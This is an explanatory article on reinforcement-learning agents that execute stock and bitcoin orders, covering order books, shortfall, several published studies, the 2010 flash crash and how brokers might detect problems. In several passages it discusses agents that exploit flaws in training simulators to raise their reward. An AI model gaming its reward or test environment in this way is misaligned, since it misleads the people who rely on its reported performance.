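# Reinforcement-learning execution agents: thin liquidity, accidental market manipulation and the design of rewards

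## How a learning execution agent works

An execution agent is a program that carries out an order to buy or sell after somebody else has made the investment decision. For example, a pension fund that wants to buy a million shares gives the order to a broker, whose program chooses when to trade, on which venue and at what price. Traditionally, people wrote the rules for such programs, such as buying a fixed number of shares every minute or keeping pace with the day's trading volume. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a reward, a number that measures how well an order went, and the program finds by trial and error which actions raise it.

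The reward does not specify how the agent should trade, so the agent may find methods that no designer thought of. This makes the technique attractive, but it also worries regulators and researchers. An agent might come to exploit or worsen moments when few others are willing to trade. It might also mislead other traders with its orders, although nobody intended it to. Both risks depend on how the agent trades and learns.

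### Orders and the order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody on the other side meets that price, the order rests in the book until someone does or the trader cancels it. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades immediately against the best resting orders. The highest resting buy price is the best bid, and the lowest resting sell price is the best ask. The difference between them is the spread, and their average is the mid-price. Prices move in minimum steps called ticks, often one cent. At each price the oldest order normally trades first, so a place near the front of the queue has some value, and a trader who cancels an order loses its place.

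*Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, an article from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, shows how a large order changes the order book. In its example, sellers offer 500 shares at 166.00, 250 at 166.01 and more at higher prices. A market order to buy 2,250 shares takes everything at the first three prices and finishes at 166.03, which becomes the new best ask. A limit order to buy 1,750 shares at no more than 166.01 gets only 750, and the other 1,000 stay in the book as the new best bid. Both orders raise the mid-price. This is market impact, the price change that a trader's own orders cause. It is temporary if it fades as new orders refill the book and permanent if it stays.

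Brokers therefore split the client's order, called the parent order, into small child orders and spread them over minutes or hours. Waiting is also risky, because the price may move against the client before the last child order trades.

### Measuring the cost

Implementation shortfall puts both costs into one number. It is the difference between the price when the order arrived and the average price obtained. Suppose a client wants 10,000 shares and the price on arrival is 50.00 dollars. The agent buys 6,000 at 50.02 and 4,000 at 50.05:

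(6,000 × 50.02 + 4,000 × 50.05) / 10,000 = 50.032

The shortfall is 3.2 cents a share, or 320 dollars in total, which is 6.4 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the order's value on arrival. For a sale, the sign reverses, so a lower average price means a larger shortfall.

The shortfall alone is not enough to determine why the price moved. If the whole market rose by three cents during those minutes, an agent that made no mistakes would have much the same shortfall as one that traded badly in a quiet market. *Right Place, Right Time* (Olby, Bacalum and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated market to split the cost into market impact and execution risk, which is hard to do for a single real order. Some brokers measure against other benchmarks, such as the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the period.

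### The learning problem

Bertsimas and Lo, and then Almgren and Chriss, developed the first mathematical models of trade execution. They made assumptions about how prices move and how trading affects them, then derived the best schedule analytically. According to MathWorks' *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trade execution*, Nevmyvaka and colleagues showed in 2006 that reinforcement learning could do without such assumptions.

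A learning agent acts in steps. At each step it receives a state, which for execution means the shares left, the time left and features of the order book, such as the spread and the volume on each side. It then takes an action: send a market order, post or cancel a limit order, or wait. A reward follows. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually as probabilities, and training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over the N steps of an order:

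J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍N−1₎]

If the reward for each purchase is the arrival price minus the price paid, multiplied by the number of shares, the two fills above earn −120 and −200. Their sum is the shortfall with its sign reversed, so an agent that maximises this reward minimises shortfall. Assigning credit is harder, because an aggressive early purchase may look cheap and then raise the price of every later one. The learning method has to attribute that later loss to the early purchase.

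Q-learning does this by estimating the value of actions. Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step the method moves its old estimate some way towards a better one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The step size α sets how fast the estimates change, and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. Over many orders, repeated updates lower the estimated value of actions that led to a bad position. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. This works best when there are few actions to choose from, and becomes awkward when the agent can divide an order in any proportion.

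Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A neural network called the actor maps each state to probabilities over actions. The agent executes many orders, and the method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. A second network, the critic, provides the expectation by predicting the total reward from each state, and the actor learns from the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted. RBC Borealis describes this design for Aiden, RBC's execution system, along with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much any single update can change the policy.

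Both methods need exploration, which means trying actions not currently thought best in order to learn their results. A Q-learning agent can pick a random action a small share of the time. A policy-gradient agent explores through the randomness of its own policy. Through exploration, an agent may discover any tactic that its permitted actions allow, and if the tactic earns reward, training will reinforce it whether or not the designer intended it.

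### A recent agent and its simulated opponents

Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, built a policy-gradient agent with unusually free control over its orders. It has 150 seconds to sell 20 or 60 lots (units of the asset), roughly 20 or 60 per cent of the volume that trades in that time in their simpler markets. Every 15 seconds it divides the unsold lots into seven fractions. It sends one as a market order, places five as limit orders at one to five ticks above the best bid, and keeps the last off the book. When a new division requires fewer orders at some price, the program cancels those at the back of the queue first. At the end, the agent sells any remaining lots with a market order.

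The reward is the revenue per lot compared with the best bid at the start. Training begins with a widely varying policy that mostly holds lots back, so that the agent works through whole orders to the end before its policy settles. The variance then falls from 1 to 0.1 over 400 updates, and Cheridito and Weiss removed the remaining randomness for the tests.

The agent was tested in three markets. The first has only noise traders, who place and cancel orders at random. The second adds tactical traders, who tend to buy when buy orders predominate and sell when sell orders predominate. In its simplest form, this volume imbalance is the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by the sum of the two. The version used in the tests also counts volume at deeper prices, with less weight. The third market adds a strategic trader who buys or sells steadily throughout, with the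 direction set by a coin toss.

The comparison included two fixed rules and a second learning agent. "Submit and leave" posts the whole order at the best ask and waits. TWAP (time-weighted average price) posts equal blocks at regular intervals. The second learning agent drew its actions from a Dirichlet distribution instead. The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated runs, in ticks per lot relative to the opening bid.

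| Simulated market | Lots | Submit and leave | TWAP | Dirichlet agent | Cheridito and Weiss's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 20 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Noise | 60 | −1.09 | −1.40 | −0.71 | −0.72 |
| Noise, tactical | 20 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Noise, tactical | 60 | −3.36 | −0.96 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Noise, tactical, strategic | 20 | −1.64 | −0.36 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Noise, tactical, strategic | 60 | −2.51 | −1.45 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

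The new agent gained between 0.09 and 1.68 ticks per lot over the better fixed rule in each row. The Dirichlet agent beat it in two of the 60-lot cases, by one or two hundredths of a tick. The gains were largest where there was most to react to, as one would expect, because neither fixed rule takes account of the order book. Results still varied widely between single orders, with a standard deviation of about two ticks in the third market, and the reward does not penalise this variation.

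The worst figure in the table, −3.36, comes from submit and leave, which shows 60 lots for sale at once. The tactical traders respond to the lopsided book by selling, and the price falls before most of the order has traded. In this market, displaying an order is enough to move the price. Without being instructed to do so, the learning agent began by keeping much of the order out of the book when it had 60 lots to sell. It also sold faster when the strategic trader was selling and more patiently when that trader was buying.

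I would not read the margins as a forecast of savings on an exchange.

The test markets follow the same rules as the training markets and differ only in their random numbers. The noise traders' behaviour comes from published estimates, except that Cheridito and Weiss multiplied the cancellation rates by 100 to keep queues short and the simulation fast.

### Where the experience comes from

An agent can gather its experience in recorded data, in an artificial market or on a real exchange.

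A replay simulator feeds the agent recorded market data, so the orders and prices are real, but the other traders do not react to the agent. If the agent buys the 500 shares on offer at 166.00, the simulator can account for the cost of using them up, as Cheridito and Weiss point out. The simulator cannot show how other traders would have changed their orders in response, and this limitation affects what the agent learns about thin markets.

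A reactive simulator fills the market with artificial traders who respond to the agent's orders. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent in a simulator of this kind, ABIDES, to avoid the limits of historical data. But the artificial traders' responses are only as realistic as the rules written for them, and an agent may learn to profit from a quirk of those rules.

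Some simulators have no other traders and use a formula for impact. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) describes one, fitted to more than 400 US stocks, in which impact grows with the square root of volume and then decays. Over 4,900 simulated orders, the better of the two agents tested paid 2.13 basis points relative to the arrival price, compared with 5.23 for a VWAP schedule. On the 500,000-dollar order worked through earlier, that difference would come to 155 dollars. The formula fits the data loosely, with a reported out-of-sample R² above 0.02, where 1 is a perfect fit. A low R² is expected because short-run price moves are mostly noise, but the real cost could still differ substantially from the simulated one.

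Training an agent on the live market is realistic, but slow and expensive. Cheridito and Weiss's training used 512,000 simulated orders (1,280 for each of 400 updates) and took under two hours on a large workstation. Running the same orders one after another in trading days of six and a half hours would take about thirteen years. If an exploratory order raises the price of 4,000 shares by two cents each, the client pays an extra 80 dollars for a single observation. That observation is also noisy, because nobody can rerun the same minute with a less aggressive order. Real traders also respond to the agent's experiments. According to RBC Borealis, an untrained agent cannot go into the real marketplace, so Aiden trained in a simulation based on historical trading data.

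### What is known of actual use

Very little is public about reinforcement learning in live execution. The closest look by a regulator is *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2023 report by the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) based on surveys and interviews from 2022. Among the firms it studied, 80 to 100 per cent of the algorithms trading equities and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all of this was supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict a price. Programmers fixed in advance how the algorithm would use the prediction. The AFM found no reinforcement learning, though most firms thought it might become promising.

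That finding applies only indirectly to brokers, because the AFM sampled firms trading at high frequency with their own money and left execution algorithms out of its scope. The fieldwork is also four years old, though Bagattini (2024), an economist at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), still described self-updating methods such as reinforcement learning as "rare in practice".

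ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) gives newer but coarse figures. Its survey from the third quarter of 2025 received 728 responses and recorded 836 uses of AI. Ten of these were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together under 2 per cent, and ESMA did not count reinforcement learning separately. Only eight respondents were Dutch and ten German, while Portugal and Malta supplied 319, so the survey could easily have missed the firms most likely to use reinforcement learning. ESMA seems to see more activity than those thirteen cases suggest, since it referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading when it announced a supervisory briefing in February 2026 (ESMA, 2026).

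J.P. Morgan launched a system named LOXM in 2017, first in Europe. FIA's *Exploring data with AI* (2018) reports that a member of the bank's staff told a conference that LOXM had learned to place limit orders through reinforcement learning, using simulated orders and simulated market impact. In 2019 the bank introduced a neural network for currency execution, which it said would replicate reinforcement learning. *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the bank later phased the model out because of its complexity and problems interpreting data. The bank turned to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients.

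RBC's Aiden is the best-documented learning execution agent in live use. Hilton, in *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, a promotional article by one of the bank's executives, dates its North American debut to 2020 and announces its launch for clients in the UK and Europe. Aiden takes more than 200 inputs and can explore new trading patterns within limits. The article does not specify those limits or give any performance figures. Risk.net, in *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, also describes Aiden as live for equities, which supports the claim that it handles clients' orders but does not show that it improves their execution.

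It is unclear whether the parameters of Aiden's network keep changing once it trades. Hilton writes that Aiden learns "both during and after the trade", and RBC's launch statement, in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets launches AI powered trading platform*, says it learns from each previous action. These descriptions could equally fit a network whose parameters change as live results come in or one whose parameters are fixed. The design that RBC Borealis published feeds the agent's own recent actions back to it as inputs, and a network with fixed parameters can adapt to those within a single order.

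## Liquidity gaps and what an agent learns from them

A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a large amount quickly without moving the price much. The spread measures the cost of trading a small amount immediately. Depth is the amount available to trade at or near the best price. Resilience is how quickly new orders refill the order book after a trade uses up part of it.

A single snapshot of the order book is enough to calculate spread and depth. Duflot and Robineau (2025), in *RL-Exec*, a study of bitcoin sales, use these definitions, where the sum runs over the price levels on one side of the book:

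spread (%) = 100 × (best ask − best bid) / mid-price

depth = Σ (size × price)

Resilience is harder to measure, because it depends on orders that nobody has sent yet.

A liquidity gap is a moment or price range with so few resting orders that a modest trade moves the price sharply. Suppose the best bid is 50.00. Sellers offer 1,000 shares at 50.01, another 1,000 at 50.02, and then nothing until 50.20, where they offer several thousand. A market order to buy 3,000 shares pays on average

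(1,000 × 50.01 + 1,000 × 50.02 + 1,000 × 50.20) / 3,000 ≈ 50.077

The last 1,000 shares cost 180 dollars more than they would have at 50.02, and the best ask jumps from 50.01 to 50.20. Before the order arrived, the spread was one cent, or 0.02 per cent of the price, so anyone judging by the spread alone would have called this market liquid.

An order for 2,000 shares would have filled at an average of only 50.015. It would still have moved the best ask to 50.20 by taking every share offered below the gap. The higher ask costs the client money only if the client has more shares to buy, but the next buyer has to pay it.

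### Four kinds of adaptation

People who say that an agent "adapts" to liquidity gaps may mean any of four things.

The agent may respond when it observes that liquidity is thin. In the example, it would buy 2,000 shares and wait for new sell orders before buying the rest, much as a careful human trader would.

An agent trained on data from liquid markets may trade the same way in a thin one. If there were nearly always plenty of sell orders between 50.02 and 50.20 during training, a buy order for 3,000 shares was nearly always cheap to fill. The agent may send the same order on a day when those sell orders are missing. Calling this "adaptation" is misleading, because the agent is applying an unchanged policy to a changed market.

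An agent may exploit a flaw in the simulator. If the simulated order book refills at the old price immediately after every purchase, which does not happen on an exchange, large and frequent purchases earn a high reward.

The agent may also cause the gap itself, in which case the thin liquidity is part of its own market impact. Its purchases may use up the orders at 50.01 and 50.02, or its steady buying may lead sellers to withdraw their orders and ask for higher prices.

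One agent can do several of these in turn. An agent that learned to empty the order book at every step in a simulator where the book refills quickly may keep doing so on an exchange, where it opens real gaps.

### What a replay simulator leaves out

A replay simulator can teach exactly this habit. Suppose the agent has 3,000 shares to buy and the recording shows the book from the example at two steps in a row. At the first step the agent buys the 2,000 shares below the gap. At the second step the simulator loads the next recorded snapshot, and this snapshot again contains 1,000 shares at 50.01, because nobody bought them on the day of the recording. The agent buys those as well. Its total cost is

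50,010 + 50,020 + 50,010 = 150,040 dollars

On an exchange where no new sell orders had arrived, the last 1,000 shares would have cost 50,200 dollars and the total would have been 150,230 dollars, which is 190 dollars more than the total calculated from the recording.

Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. In a replay, the agent's action changes how many shares it has left to buy, but the next order book is the same whether the agent bought ten shares or emptied the book. The agent therefore cannot learn from this training that emptying the book makes later purchases more expensive.

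The immediate cost is still correct. If the agent orders 3,000 shares at once, the replay fills the last 1,000 at 50.20, so the agent learns to stop at the edge of the gap. It also learns to buy everything below the gap again at the next step. Over ten steps it could buy 20,000 shares at an average of 50.015, although the book never held more than 2,000 at those prices.

Someone watching this agent train might well praise it for avoiding gaps, and its behaviour would be sensible in a market that refilled between steps. Whether it has learned a skill or an error depends on how quickly the book refills relative to the length of a step, and a replay does not show how the book would have refilled after the agent's own trades.

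Designers can add an impact formula to the recording or train the agent in a reactive simulator instead. Three recent studies used different approaches and also differed in whether the agent could observe liquidity.

### Inferring liquidity from the price

Macrì and Lillo (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution when Liquidity is Time-Varying*, hid liquidity from the agent altogether. Their agent sells 20 shares in ten steps, starting from a price of 10 dollars. The simulation has no order book and no other traders. If the agent sells v shares in a step, two equations determine the price:

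price received = previous mid-price − αv

new mid-price = previous mid-price − κv + noise

Here α sets the temporary impact and κ the permanent impact, and higher values mean a thinner market. The market reacts to the agent only through this formula.

With constant values of 0.002 for α and 0.001 for κ, the cheapest schedule on average is TWAP, which sells equal slices, here two shares at every step. Temporary impact costs 10 × 0.002 × 2² = 0.08 dollars. Permanent impact costs 0.001 × 2 × 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 0.18 dollars, because each sale lowers the price of every later one. The total is 0.26 dollars on a 200-dollar order, or 13 basis points.

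The agent learns by double deep Q-learning, which uses one neural network to choose the action and another to estimate its value, because a single network tends to overestimate that value. One version of the agent observes only the shares left and the time, and another also observes the mid-price. Neither observes α or κ, so both have to infer how liquid the market is.

Macrì and Lillo then let both coefficients rise or fall steadily during the order. Selling early is cheaper when impact rises, and waiting is cheaper when it falls. They trained some agents on 10,000 simulated orders in a single kind of market, and others on 10,000 orders in each kind. The table shows the average shortfall in dollars over 5,000 test orders. The optimum is the cost of the schedule that Macrì and Lillo calculated with full knowledge of how impact would change.

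| Market in the test | Training | Optimum | TWAP | Agent without price | Agent with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant impact | Same market | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.270 | 0.265 |
| Rising impact | Same market | 0.145 | 0.233 | 0.240 | 0.194 |
| Falling impact | Same market | 0.257 | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.288 |
| Rising impact | Both markets | 0.145 | 0.233 | 0.255 | 0.132 |
| Falling impact | Both markets | 0.257 | 0.359 | 0.370 | 0.246 |

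The last two rows are closest to real use, because a broker does not know in advance which way liquidity will go. When the agent could not see the price, it could not tell the two markets apart and did slightly worse than equal slices in both. It did much better than equal slices in both when it could see the price.

The price is so informative here because Macrì and Lillo's simulation has almost no noise, with volatility set to 0.00001. At the starting values of κ, a sale of two shares lowers the mid-price by 0.0002 dollars in the market where impact rises and by 0.004 dollars in the market where it falls. Random price movements are far smaller than either drop, so one sale reveals which market the agent is in. On an exchange, ordinary price movements are often much larger than the effect of a single child order, so the same inference would take many more observations.

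The comparison in those last two rows is also flawed. The agent's average cost is lower than the optimum, which is impossible if both figures are for the same problem, and there is too little noise for luck to be a plausible explanation. Macrì and Lillo describe the agent as performing as well as the optimal solution, but the mismatch suggests that the optimum was calculated for a slightly different problem from the one the agent faced. The agent's advantage over TWAP does not depend on the optimum, though it would be more convincing without this anomaly.

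In Macrì and Lillo's last experiment, α and κ vary randomly around the constant values used earlier. The benchmark is an approximate formula by Barger and Lorig that uses the true parameters. When α and κ return slowly to their averages, trading by the formula costs 0.313 dollars, compared with 0.279 for the agent, or 0.257 if the agent's inputs include the price. When they return quickly, the formula's cost is 0.502 dollars and the agent's is 0.320, or 0.316 with the price. Macrì and Lillo conclude that the agent finds better solutions where no exact one is available.

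The paper gives no TWAP figure for this experiment, but it can be estimated. The cost of a fixed schedule is proportional to the coefficients, whose expected values stay at their averages throughout, so TWAP should again cost about 0.26 dollars. By that estimate, the formula was a poor benchmark. The agent with the price roughly matched TWAP in the slow case, and both agents did worse than TWAP in the fast case.

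### Observing the volume on offer

In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) gave their agent direct information about liquidity and placed it in a simulated market that responds to its actions. The queue-reactive model treats each price level as a queue of orders. Simulated traders add orders, cancel them and trade against them at rates that depend on the length of the queue. Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum, who developed the model, fitted it to trading in France Télécom shares in Paris between January 2010 and March 2012.

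When a purchase empties the best ask, the model's reference price moves up one tick with probability 0.7. If it moves, the model draws a completely new set of queues around the new price with probability 0.85. A fresh and typically full book therefore follows about six times in ten (0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595). The average immediate rise in the mid-price is

(1 + 0.7 × 0.85) / 2 ≈ 0.80 ticks

When a purchase takes the whole best ask, the price rises at once and then tends to fall back. When it takes only half, the price does not move at once but then drifts upwards. So the market's reaction to the agent depends on the size of the trade relative to the queue.

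The agent has ten minutes to buy 25 units, where one unit is the average size of an order. Every 25 seconds it can buy nothing, half the volume at the best ask, or all of it. It observes the time, the units left, the best ask price and the volumes at the best bid and best ask. The reward is the negative of the shortfall, minus a penalty for units left at the end.

Espana and colleagues also trained agents that had fewer inputs and could buy only all or nothing. Their results show how much the information about liquidity helped. The table gives average rewards over 20,000 test orders, for which TWAP averaged −0.365.

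| Inputs besides time and units left | Permitted purchases | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best ask price | None, all | −0.386 |
| Best ask price, ask volume | None, all | −0.325 |
| Best ask price, ask volume, bid volume | None, all | −0.290 |
| Best ask price, ask volume, bid volume | None, half, all | −0.259 |

Without information about volume, the agent did worse than splitting the order into equal slices. It did better when given the ask volume and improved again when the bid volume was added, presumably because the balance of the two helps to predict the next price move. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that an agent can respond to thin liquidity it observes. The agent's timing also supports this, since it finished quickly when there was plenty on offer at the best ask and took longer when there was not.

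With a tick of one cent, the best agent paid about 1.04 ticks per unit and TWAP paid 1.46. A simple rule that also takes account of depth, buying half the volume at the best ask every second step, is a more demanding comparison. Its average reward was −0.342, or a cost of 1.37 ticks per unit. Results for single orders varied much more than these averages, and the agent's reward had a standard deviation of 0.631. The agent left 0.045 per cent of orders incomplete, and Espana and colleagues included the cost of a final purchase for those orders.

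The result depends on how the model refills the book. At about seven events per second, some 175 orders, cancellations and trades happen between two of the agent's decisions, which gives the queues time to recover. The model also treats a price change that the agent caused like any other, so simulated sellers never respond to five minutes of buying by raising their prices. An agent that empties the best ask and then waits for the price to fall back may have learned something true about France Télécom shares or may have learned the refilling rule, and the reward is the same in both cases.

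Espana and colleagues tested how far the policy depended on the rule by varying both refilling probabilities between 0.5 and 1 without retraining the agent. The agent did better than the best fixed schedule throughout this range, by up to 27 per cent. This is evidence that the policy does not work only under the probabilities used in training. But the rates at which traders add and cancel orders stayed the same, so the test did not cover a market where traders had largely stopped posting orders.

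An agent may not use the market information it receives. Karpe and Fang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*, trained an execution agent in the reactive simulator ABIDES. The agent received order book signals but in some scenarios still settled on splitting the order into equal slices.

### Bitcoin replays with an impact formula

Duflot and Robineau's agent sees more of the order book than the other two. Its inputs include prices and sizes at 20 levels on each side, so it could observe a gap behind a narrow spread. It sells bitcoin for dollars over 30, 60 or 120 minutes, choosing at each step what fraction of the remainder to sell.

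The simulated market replays recorded data and adds the price impact of the agent's own sales. Each sale lowers the price the agent receives by an amount that grows less than proportionally with the size of the sale, and this effect then decays exponentially. The agent also pays fees, and its orders arrive one snapshot late. No simulated traders respond to the agent.

The formula partly fixes the replay problem, because a large sale now worsens the prices the agent gets later. But it does not reproduce a gap. After the agent has used up several price levels, the next snapshot restores them all and the formula makes the price somewhat worse. On an exchange, the agent might find an empty range. The simulator also scales the impact by the recorded liquidity, which does not include any thinning that the agent's earlier sales would have caused.

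Duflot and Robineau trained the agent on data from January 2020 and tested it on 27 days in February, with ten starting times a day. They compared it with TWAP and with a schedule that sells more when the order book is deeper. The table gives the agent's average daily advantage in basis points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the comparison with TWAP.

| Time allowed | Advantage over TWAP | Interval | Advantage over depth-weighted schedule |
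|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.25 | 0.95 to 3.60 | 2.68 |
| 60 minutes | 7.59 | 4.71 to 10.74 | 7.70 |
| 120 minutes | 22.96 | 18.04 to 28.35 | 23.02 |

The advantage is 200 to 300 dollars on a million-dollar sale over 30 minutes. Its sign did not change when Duflot and Robineau halved and doubled the impact's half-life and scaled the impact's size by factors from 0.5 to 3.

They attribute the growing advantage to the greater freedom of a longer window. That may be right, but an agent that tends to sell early will also beat an even schedule whenever the price falls, and a longer window gives the price more time to fall. The study has no baseline that sells everything at the start, which would help to separate these explanations. Unlike Espana and colleagues, they also did not train an agent without the depth inputs. The results therefore establish an advantage in this simulator over one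 month, but do not show that it comes from responding to liquidity.

None of the three studies directly measures what happens when an agent applies its learned behavior in a crisis. Macrì and Lillo could have taken an agent trained only on falling impact and tested it in a market where impact rises, but they did not. Duflot and Robineau note that their single month of test data may not represent some conditions, including periods of stress.

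Evidence about simulator flaws is also mostly indirect. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021), which turns the ABIDES simulator into a training environment, reports positive spikes in an execution agent's reward and attributes them to "rare unrealistic behaviors of the synthetic market". The spikes show that a simulator's flaws can raise an agent's reward, but not that the agent had learned to seek them out. Reinforcement learning would still favour any action that made the spikes more common.

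### Several learning agents in one market

An agent trained alone treats all other traders as part of its environment. If many brokers use such agents, each agent will face conditions that the others helped create. In the earlier example, two agents may both observe 2,000 shares below the gap and both send an order for that amount, which is a sensible response to the book each one observes. The first to arrive pays an average of 50.015. The second pays 50.20, or 370 dollars more in total for the same number of shares.

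In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, Dicks and Gebbie (2022) first added a single learning agent to a market of simple artificial traders. The relation between trade size and price change kept its shape. Most of the market's other statistical properties also persisted, but the Hurst exponent, which describes whether price moves tend to continue or reverse, fell when the agent began to split its order. When the agent traded larger volumes, it could also weaken the usual tendency of purchases to follow purchases and sales to follow sales.

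In *Many learning agents interacting with an agent-based market model*, Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie (2023) then put several learning agents into one market. Some bought and others sold. All could use market orders, and some could also use limit orders. They traded with fast liquidity providers, who post most of the resting orders, and with simple liquidity takers, who trade against those orders. The reward balanced the cost of trading against a penalty for failing to finish on time. Dicks and colleagues varied the number of agents, the size of their orders and the information they learned from.

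The simulated market's statistics came closer to those of real trading data when the learning agents were present. Dicks and colleagues consider such agents necessary in models of this kind, though adding them was not enough to reproduce the full complexity of real data. The result supports the general point that learning agents change the market they trade in, but it does not establish that they make liquidity gaps more frequent or deeper.

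The finding affects how much one can trust a test with a single agent. If learning agents change how the market behaves, a simulator fitted to data that predates them will become less accurate as more firms adopt them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

An execution program can make a thin market worse without learning anything. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

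Press accounts of the report agree that a mutual fund wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the contracts were worth about 4.1 billion dollars, and prices were already falling and liquidity was reduced on the day of the sale. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the fund's selling program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

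The sale took about 20 minutes. A sale of this size would usually have taken five hours, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Posner in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The index fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes after the sale set off aggressive selling of the futures, according to an Associated Press report in Investment Executive, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*.

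Limiting a trader to 9 per cent of the volume would normally have seemed cautious, because its trades should be hard to notice if high volume means that many people are willing to trade. But in a frightened market, volume can rise while liquidity falls, since volume counts trades that have already happened and liquidity depends on the orders still available.

Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Short-term traders buy them but do not want to keep them, so they quickly sell them to each other. Volume rises to 30,000, and the program now sells 2,700, although nobody has become more willing to hold the contracts. The program's own sales have helped to raise the volume that makes it sell faster. There was plenty of trading that afternoon. If the program kept to its 9 per cent, about 830,000 contracts must have changed hands while it sold its 75,000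 (75,000 / 0.09).

The staff report treats the sale as the main trigger but does not treat every large sale as dangerous. In a passage that the SEC Historical Society quotes, it links extreme price movements to stressed markets, "especially if the automated execution algorithm does not take prices into account". Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes another lesson from the staff report, that execution programs and other trading algorithms can quickly erode liquidity when they interact.

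In terms of the four kinds of adaptation, the program applied a rule suited to ordinary days in a thin market and then made that market thinner. A learning agent could acquire the same rule. If high volume and a deep book nearly always occur together in its training data, training gives the agent no incentive to distinguish them, and it may learn to sell faster whenever volume rises. An agent that observes the depth of the book and the price is more likely to slow down, but only if its training included episodes in which volume rose while depth disappeared.

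The fault would also be harder to find beforehand. The fund's program followed a rule that fits into one sentence, and a reader could have asked what it would do in a panic. In a neural network, the same rule would be spread over thousands of parameters, so someone would have to test the agent in simulated panics to discover it.

### What a performance report would show

A broker's ordinary performance report shows the average shortfall, a comparison with a benchmark such as VWAP, and the share of each order that the agent completed. These measures largely determine whether anyone notices that an agent has adapted to liquidity gaps.

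By grouping orders by spread and depth at the time of trading, a broker can fairly easily see whether the agent responds to observed thinness. An agent that responds takes longer over orders in thin markets and trades less at each step, and its costs there should be lower than those of a fixed schedule.

If an agent carries over a habit from liquid markets, the same grouping will show unusually high costs in thin markets. These costs can be hard to see in an overall average. If 990 orders cost 2 basis points each and ten orders in thin markets cost 40 each, the average is 2.38. A manager who sees the average rise from 2 to 2.38 would probably put it down to chance.

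An agent that exploits a simulator's flaw looks excellent while the broker relies on simulated results. Its costs in live trading are then disappointing, and the live report does not show why. The broker could detect the discrepancy by comparing each order's predicted and actual cost, but may need many orders to tell a poor simulator from an unlucky month.

Gaps that the agent causes itself are the hardest to detect, because its own trades move the VWAP against which the broker measures it. In the opening example, the agent bought 3,000 shares at an average of 7.2 cents more than the mid-price of 50.005 on arrival. If other traders bought 3,000 shares at 50.01 during the same minute, the VWAP of all trades is 50.043, and the agent's average price is only 3.3 cents above it. If nobody else traded, the VWAP is the agent's own average price and the difference is zero.

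Implementation shortfall does not have this defect, but it does not show whose order opened the gap. If an agent buys 2,000 shares and ten seconds later pays 50.20 for the rest, its shortfall is the same whether its own first order or somebody else's emptied the book. The agent may not be able to tell either. The inputs that Espana and colleagues used describe the current book, where a short queue looks the same whoever shortened it. An agent that also receives its own recent trades as inputs, as in the published design of RBC's Aiden, at least has the information it would need to tell the difference.

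The broker can settle the simplest cases, such as when 2,000 shares disappeared from the offer because the agent bought them, by matching the times of its own orders to a record of the book. It is harder to tell whether sellers withdrew their orders because they suspected a large buyer, since they might have withdrawn them anyway. In a reactive simulator, one can rerun the same market without the agent and compare the two books, but this only works for simulated sellers.

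Some gaps cost the client nothing. An agent with exactly 2,000 shares to buy completes the order at once at an average price of 50.015, which would look good in any performance report. Its purchase leaves the best ask at 50.20, so the next buyer pays an extra 19 cents, which the client's report does not include. An agent allowed to trade in both directions might even profit from such a move.

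## Trading that moves the price in the agent's own favour

A trader who buys 2,000 shares and pushes the best ask from 50.01 to 50.20 has raised the price of the shares they now own. They can profit only by selling, which pushes the price down again. If the sale moves the price as far as the purchase did, the trader gains nothing from the price move and loses the cost of trading.

Trade-based manipulation means moving a price by trading, in order to profit from the move. Manipulation through displayed orders misleads other traders and need not involve a trade. To profit from trade-based manipulation, a trader must either move the price further with its purchases than with its sales, or own something else whose value depends on the price.

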